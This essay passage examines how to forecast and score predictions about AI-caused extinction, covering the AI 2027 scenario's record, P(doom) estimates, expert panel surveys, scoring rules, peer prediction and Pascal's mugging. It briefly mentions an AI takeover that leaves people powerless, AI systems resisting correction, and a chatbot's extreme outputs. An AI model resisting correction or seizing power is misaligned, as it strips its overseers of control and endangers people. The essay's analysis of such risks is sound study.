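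The 65% figure also depends on how the authors averaged the results. Averaging the 15 predictions individually instead of by category would have given 75%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they considered less important. One of their original graphs also contained an error. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 66% of the speed shown in the faulty graph, but at 104% of the speed in the model the graph was supposed to show. Reporting both figures was good practice because either one alone would have been misleading.

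The authors' verdict that most of the scenario's verbal predictions were on schedule deserves less weight. They admit that some of these predictions described things that were already true in April 2025. Others had no clear threshold. For example, the scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader complained that the word was undefined. It also said that chatbots would cause no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users, and the authors were unsure how far this counted against the prediction.

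Outsiders have also examined the scenario. The website *AI 2027 Tracker*, whose creator has no connection to the authors, uses AI agents to gather evidence on each dated claim. FutureSearch, whose own central date was 2032, found an "unnerving" number of parallels between the scenario and real events, but said it couldn't measure how many of the details were right.

Even numerical grades can be misread. A critic writing for Second Thoughts took one grade to mean that AI had sped up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. One of the scenario's authors replied that the pace of progress was 17% behind the forecast, and added that AI companies' revenue was further ahead of the scenario than when they had graded it.

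The authors have also changed their predicted dates. They moved them later during 2025. In April 2026 they moved them about a year and a half earlier, after progress on METR's measure sped up and new coding agents impressed them. You would expect changes in both directions from people who follow the evidence.

### From better machines to extinction or utopia

Suppose Nadia gives a 60% probability to the sceptical view that AI will stall before it becomes superintelligent. She gives 20% to the pessimistic view that superintelligence will arrive and kill everyone, and 20% to the optimistic view that it will arrive and end poverty. Then AI reaches the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Suppose this had a 2.3% chance on the sceptical view and a 16% chance on each of the other two.

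By Bayes' rule, Nadia's probability for the sceptical view falls to 18%, and the other two rise to 41% each. So a correct forecast of AI's abilities supports the claims about extinction and utopia equally. Even if further results of this kind ruled out the sceptical view, neither of the others could rise above 50%.

Forecasters therefore need a record of accurate predictions about how AI systems behave and how people respond to them before their forecasts about extinction earn trust. For example, they could predict whether a fault that developers trained out of one model will return in the next, or how soon governments will act after a serious accident.

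Optimists need a record of whether new technology makes goods cheaper and who gets them. The tournament gives them some reason for caution, because both superforecasters and experts underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecasts for 2024 were $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, respectively, but it cost $7.50. Ending scarcity would also require people or machines to build a great deal of equipment, and a clever design doesn't guarantee that they can build it quickly or cheaply.

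Sceptics who were wrong about what AI can do can still be right about the danger. In 2022 Pinker also argued that there was no reason to imagine an intelligent tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". His poor forecasts of AI's abilities are little evidence against that argument. But people who felt safe only because AI seemed weak now need a better reason to feel safe.

It isn't clear how quickly forecasting skill fades as questions become less familiar. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises this problem for AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. One less familiar kind is the conditional question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts about superintelligence are usually conditional too.

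More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to know whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. If they do, that will be better evidence than the scores from 2025, though eight years is still much shorter than the time until 2100.

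## Probabilities and stakes for outcomes nobody can score

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but many people estimate its probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". People in the field call such an estimate P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, joked that anyone who finds the question too complicated can "just make up a number". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim.

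Shendruk also described Hubinger's figure as the chance of destruction by 2030, but the figure covers the decade from September 2026, which ends in 2036. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over the decade would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030. People who reject these estimates still need to quote them with the correct dates.

### Whether "25%" means anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't act on these probabilities. They look for a base rate, a theory or a forecaster's record that could justify such an estimate.

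An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed comparison cases for AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these are no help in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because they understand the physics well. There is no comparable theory of how AI companies and governments behave.

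Readers can still check a forecaster's record, but a good record on elections is little reason to trust someone's forecast of extinction. Forecasters also disagree widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median expert estimate was 3%, and the median superforecaster estimate was 0.38%.

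In November 2026 Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, and that this was higher than the odds betting markets gave Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) awarded him a point for the phrase. But Rubio's nomination is also a one-off event, so Pinker's comparison assumes that one-off events can have probabilities. The better objection is that traders can learn from past elections and lose money if they misjudge Rubio, while people forecasting extinction have neither check.

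Alexander had already defended such probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. One of his arguments is that percentages can express differences that words are too coarse to capture. It is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda Galaxy, but the second would require overturning known physics.

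Alexander also argues that giving a probability doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If you know that a coin is biased but not which way, you should also say 50%, although you know much less about it. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence a number is based on can ask the person who gave it.

His strongest evidence is that some people are good at assigning probabilities to one-off events. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives one-off political events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. An oil trader who relied on that number would do better than one who picked another at random. Such probabilities can therefore be useful, but this track record covers only questions whose answers people eventually learn, so it doesn't show that anyone's 20% estimate for extinction is equally reliable.

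One of Alexander's arguments is weaker. He writes that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, but complete ignorance doesn't determine a number. If that person divided the future into extinction, utopia and everything else, the same reasoning would give extinction a probability of one third.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and object only to basing policy on these estimates of extinction risk. A 25% chance of extinction by 2100 is a meaningful estimate because it limits what else a person can consistently believe. Someone who gives that estimate can't also give extinction by 2050 a 30% chance, and if some discovery would raise the estimate, learning that it's absent has to lower it. An estimate can meet these requirements and still be badly wrong.

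People can misunderstand one another even when they give numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her estimate of 15% as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

### What a panel of experts expected in 2026

The best current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It regularly surveys more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

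The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists answered questions about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. They considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

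| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These probabilities cover AI killing everyone within five years, as well as smaller disasters, such as one that kills one person in eight. They don't cover a takeover that leaves people alive but powerless. Existential catastrophe can include such a takeover, so an expert could consistently give 10% here and 25% to existential catastrophe.

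The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher with rapid progress, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Neither ratio measures the effect of speeding up AI, because a world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation.

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. Experts attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI, compared with 30% of the risk if progress is slow.

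Panelists also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters were therefore not uniformly less worried than the experts about AI.

Some of the answers can be scored soon. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cybercrime. The median expert expected that figure to be $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

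Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question was broader than the panel's, but people also tend to attend such summits because they are worried.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Someone can reasonably expect AI to do good and still give a catastrophe a 5% chance.

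### Why ordinary scoring fails

Forecasters can be paid for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting your true probability gives you the best expected score. The best-known is the Brier score:

$$\text{score} = (p - x)^2$$

Here p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If you believe an event has a 25% chance, your expected score is:

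$$0.25\,(1-p)^2 + 0.75\,p^2$$

This is lowest, at 0.1875, if you report 25%. Reporting either 0% or 50% raises it to 0.25.

The rule fails for extinction because nobody will be around to score the forecast if it happens. The first term disappears, and only p² is left to minimize. A forecaster who believes the chance is 25% does best by reporting zero. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking someone whether the firm that pays them will go bankrupt. They get paid only if the firm survives, so their best answer is that it certainly will.

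Forecasters can have a reason to be honest about all their forecasts even when only a few will be checked. For example, an organizer could ask them about ten studies and then repeat one chosen at random. This works because the choice of study doesn't depend on the result. Whether an extinction forecast can be checked does depend on the result, because nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened.

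Even if somebody could score the forecasts, good forecasts of rare events would be very hard to tell from bad ones. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million, the error worsens their Brier score on that question by only 0.0001 on average. Saying 60% for a fair coin toss worsens it by a hundred times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to tell reliably from Brier scores which forecaster is better.

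They use this to argue that overestimates of extinction could go unnoticed. But underestimates are equally hard to notice with the Brier score, since the expected penalty for saying one in a million when the truth is 1% is also 0.0001 points. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes that underestimate about eight times as much as the reverse error, but it would still take many rare events to notice either. A good general forecasting record therefore can't show whether someone is too alarmed or too complacent about extinction.

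### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward forecasts without waiting for the outcome:

1. The organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into teams that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. Once everyone has answered, the organizers pay each forecaster according to how close that prediction was.

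Karger and colleagues use an example to illustrate the idea that the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the answer carefully yourself. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They can write zero without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or arrive at 500 million after serious work.

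All three answers are stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if they know that one of them always does the work, and they expect anyone who does it to reach the same figure, then 500 million is the only answer worth giving.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting questions in June 2021, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The answers would be known by the end of the month. One group competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts came to the real outcomes. A second group competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. The organizers drew the third group's winners at random, regardless of accuracy.

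The first two groups were almost equally accurate. Their median errors were 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the third group's average error, while the third group's own median was 0.34 below it. When participants gave a range of possible values, those scored on real outcomes did slightly better than those who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts.

This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be nearly right, rather than one another. Two equally skilled teams might behave differently. The questions were also about the next few weeks, so participants could find plenty of relevant data.

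In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or sets of policies. The teams' estimates were similar. But nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't adopt, so the study shows that the method is practical, but not that its answers are right.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used similar incentives. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for some questions they also earned rewards for predicting their peers' forecasts.

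### Peer prediction and self-resolving markets

Peer prediction is an older method for questions that nobody can check. It relies on the idea that two people who examine the same thing should often notice the same signs.

Suppose 20% of AI models are dangerous. A tester has an 80% chance of seeing a warning sign in a dangerous model and a 10% chance in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, a tester who sees a sign should put the probability that a second tester will see one at 57%. A tester who sees no sign should put it at 14%.

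The organizer asks each tester only whether they saw a sign. A "yes" counts as a 57% forecast that the other tester will say "yes", and a "no" counts as a 14% forecast. The organizer grades these forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. If the other tester is honest, a tester who saw a sign can expect a score of 0.25 for saying "yes" and 0.43 for saying "no", so they can expect to do better by answering honestly.

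But the testers can do better by cheating together. If both always say "no", each scores 0.02, against an average of 0.15 if both are honest. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann describes, players of a simple peer-prediction game soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more. A group paid a flat fee answered more truthfully. The game made cheating easy, though, because people played it many times and honesty took no effort.

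In a 2025 study, Atanasov and colleagues scored forecasters of low-probability events against a combination of other people's forecasts. According to Lehmann, this made them more accurate than forecasters who received no such reward, and about as accurate as those who received Brier scores. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and found too little evidence to recommend using them yet.

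Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that settles itself. Participants arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last forecast then stands in for the truth, because the person who made it had the most information. The last few participants receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for improving on the forecast before theirs:

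$$\text{payment} = r \ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

Here r is the final forecast, q is yours and q₀ is the one before yours. Suppose the forecast stands at 10% and you raise it to 20%. You earn 0.13 if the market closes at 30% and lose 0.08 if it closes at 5%. If everyone repeats 10%, nobody earns anything, so this market doesn't reward the trick that worked for the two testers.

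An early participant who lies gains little, because many later participants will bring their own information. Someone near the end could mislead the final forecaster, so the last few receive a flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But the proof assumes participants start from the same prior and have independent information. Pessimists and optimists about AI start from very different priors, and many have read the same essays. Later participants might therefore add opinions to the market without adding much evidence.

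### Agreement is not accuracy

All of these methods reward agreement with other people, who may all be wrong. Karger and colleagues give a model in which a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize for matching others. The best forecast is then a weighted average:

$$f = \frac{\alpha \times \text{own estimate} + \pi \times \text{expected forecast of others}}{\alpha + \pi}$$

The weight α measures how much she cares about the truth, and π measures how much she cares about the prize. If she expects others to reach her own estimate, she reports it. Suppose instead that she believes the risk of extinction is 20%, expects the other team to say 2%, and gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth. She should then report 3.8%. With the same weights, a sceptic who believes the risk is 0.1% and expects the others to say 25% should report about 22.5%.

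Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with good records have no reason to expect bias from one another. This is plausible for elections, where a biased forecaster soon loses money or reputation, but no forecaster has ever been corrected this way about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians now give future forecasters an obvious number to copy.

These methods also discourage people from using information that others lack. In an early computer game, two players earned points if they gave a picture the same label. Lehmann points out that a player who recognized an Iberian lynx would do better to write "lynx", because the other player probably wouldn't know the species. An AI company employee who knew about an alarming unpublished result would have the same reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, since someone on the other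 team might know it too. If each of 50 members has an independent 10% chance of knowing, there is only a 0.5% chance that none does. But the members' chances of knowing are much smaller if the company keeps the secret well, and they may not be independent.

People can also easily confuse a prediction about others' answers with a prediction about the world. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked the experts what percentage of panelists would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. It corrected the report after readers pointed out the difference.

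The share of votes an outcome is expected to get can differ greatly from its chance of winning a majority. One expert might be certain that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would give 23% as the expected share, but only the second thinks the rapid scenario has any chance of winning a majority. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

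The spring 2026 survey avoided this problem by asking experts for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. Their median date for this, if it happened at all, was 2050. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so it would be wrong to report that experts think AGI will probably arrive by then.

### Bets that pay in advance

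Bets on verifiable predictions, which Pinker recommends, can test whether people mean what they say. But someone who bet on extinction and won could never collect, as Bostrom noted, so the sceptic has to pay first.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can use the money even if AI does end the world by then. Caplan collects only if it doesn't, so he can use his winnings too.

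The terms imply a minimum chance that Yudkowsky gave extinction by 2030, but that minimum depends on what he could earn on the money over 13 years. If he could only match inflation, the minimum is 50%, since below that he would expect to pay back more than he received. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129, and he would break even with a 35% chance of extinction. If he could earn 5.5%, it would grow to about $200, and he would break even with no chance of extinction.

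Caplan thought the risk was tiny, so for him the bet was a loan at 5.5% interest above inflation, which he had to trust Yudkowsky to repay. With only $100 at stake, either man might have accepted poor terms to make a point in public.

Larger stakes wouldn't solve the problem completely. Someone who was 90% sure of extinction by 2030 could borrow from a bank at ordinary interest rates, so they would have no reason to offer a sceptic much better terms. A prepaid bet can therefore understate how pessimistic someone is. It also settles only what happens by its deadline, so Caplan would win even if AI killed everyone in 2031.

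Optimists have a milder version of the same problem. If superintelligence made almost everything free, the winnings from a bet on abundance would be worth very little. So an optimist should also want the money up front and agree to repay it with interest if scarcity continues.

### When the stakes replace the evidence

When people can't easily defend a probability, they sometimes argue that the stakes are so high that the probability hardly matters. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything a person gives up by believing in God.

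Bostrom showed where this can lead in *Pascal's Mugging*, a short 2009 dialogue named after a problem Yudkowsky described in 2007. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic powers to give Pascal an enormous number of extra happy days. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that this is true. If the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, Pascal gains 100 days on average, so handing over the wallet looks like a good trade. If Pascal names a lower probability, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days.

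Arguments about extinction can work in a similar way if they count everyone who might ever live. Their conclusions then depend heavily on numbers that nobody can check, as Clancy shows. He asked whether speeding up science is good for humanity, given that it may help someone engineer a deadly virus. The tournament experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of Clancy's model, faster science is a mistake under the experts' figures if the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present welfare. Under the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more.

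The expected number of lives saved can be large even without counting future generations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) discusses an AI safety institute that his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is right if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure would be about 800,000. Either way, it is hard to know whether an institute can achieve the reduction, and the size of the world's population is no evidence that it can.

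In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy for estimates like these. He treated each one as a noisy measurement and shrank it towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve, the result is:

$$\text{adjusted estimate} = \frac{\text{prior mean} \times \text{error variance} + \text{estimate} \times \text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

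Variance measures how widely values are spread. Suppose the benefits of similar projects have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and someone calculates that a new project has a benefit of 100. If the calculation has an error variance of 99, the adjusted estimate is:

$$\frac{0 \times 99 + 100 \times 1}{1 + 99} = 1$$

With a much more careful calculation, with an error variance of only 1, the adjusted estimate would be 50. So the remedy discounts large claims when the evidence for them is poor compared with what people already know, not simply because they are large.

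It also deals with the mugger. Suppose the typical error grows in proportion to the promise, so that an estimate of 10 has an error variance of 100, and an estimate of 100 has an error variance of 10,000. The adjusted estimates are then about 0.1 and 0.01, so the mugger makes his offer less attractive by promising more.

But the result depends heavily on the prior. In the first example, estimates should rarely be more than 20 or 30 away from zero, so an estimate of 100 should make you doubt your assumptions. Suppose you had allowed a 1% chance that the project belonged to a rare group whose benefits have a variance of 10,000. The same estimate, with the same error variance, would then shrink only to about 99, because an ordinary project would almost never produce an estimate that high.

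Huge errors may also be more common than a bell curve allows, which would justify more shrinkage. Someone who uses the formula to dismiss work on AI safety therefore has to argue both that projects with enormous benefits are very rare and that the estimate is very unreliable.

### Treating uncertainty as safety

The opposite mistake is to treat a risk as zero because nobody can estimate it well. No base rate, theory or record supports an estimate of zero either. If you find a 0.01% and a 10% chance of extinction equally plausible, your overall probability is about 5%, because the higher figure contributes almost all of the average.

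Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that unsure forecasters will report the higher end of their range, which would inflate their estimates. But in this example, 5% is the correct average, and it would be inflated only if 10% were less plausible than the forecaster thought. Shrinkage toward a prior also works in both directions. If your prior is 5%, a weak argument that the risk is one in a million should lower your estimate only slightly.

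Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked for policies that would still help if the risk were high.

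Their best defence is that the burden of proof isn't equal. They think a state that limits people's freedom must give reasons that reasonable people can't simply reject. But holding governments to that standard doesn't make extinction any less likely.

Many people who fear extinction from AI reply that their argument differs from Pascal's because their probabilities aren't tiny. Most researchers in the survey that Alexander cites gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar loss of power. People insure their houses against fire, even though the chance of one in any year is well under 1%. If a 5% or 10% chance of extinction is even roughly right, nobody needs to count unborn generations to justify a large effort to prevent it.

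The reply is sound but incomplete, because a mugger could also claim a 10% chance of keeping his promise. The reasons for the probability should be just as convincing when much less is at stake. Evidence that AI systems resist correction would meet that standard, unlike the argument that extinction would be terrible.

A large risk also doesn't guarantee that any particular person can reduce it. A government that can delay or regulate AI might change a 10% risk substantially. One mathematician who switches to AI safety might have a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. With more than eight billion lives at stake, that would still save about eight on average, but nobody could tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a trillion chance. So the mathematician faces the problem of Pascal's mugging even if the danger is as likely as the researchers think.
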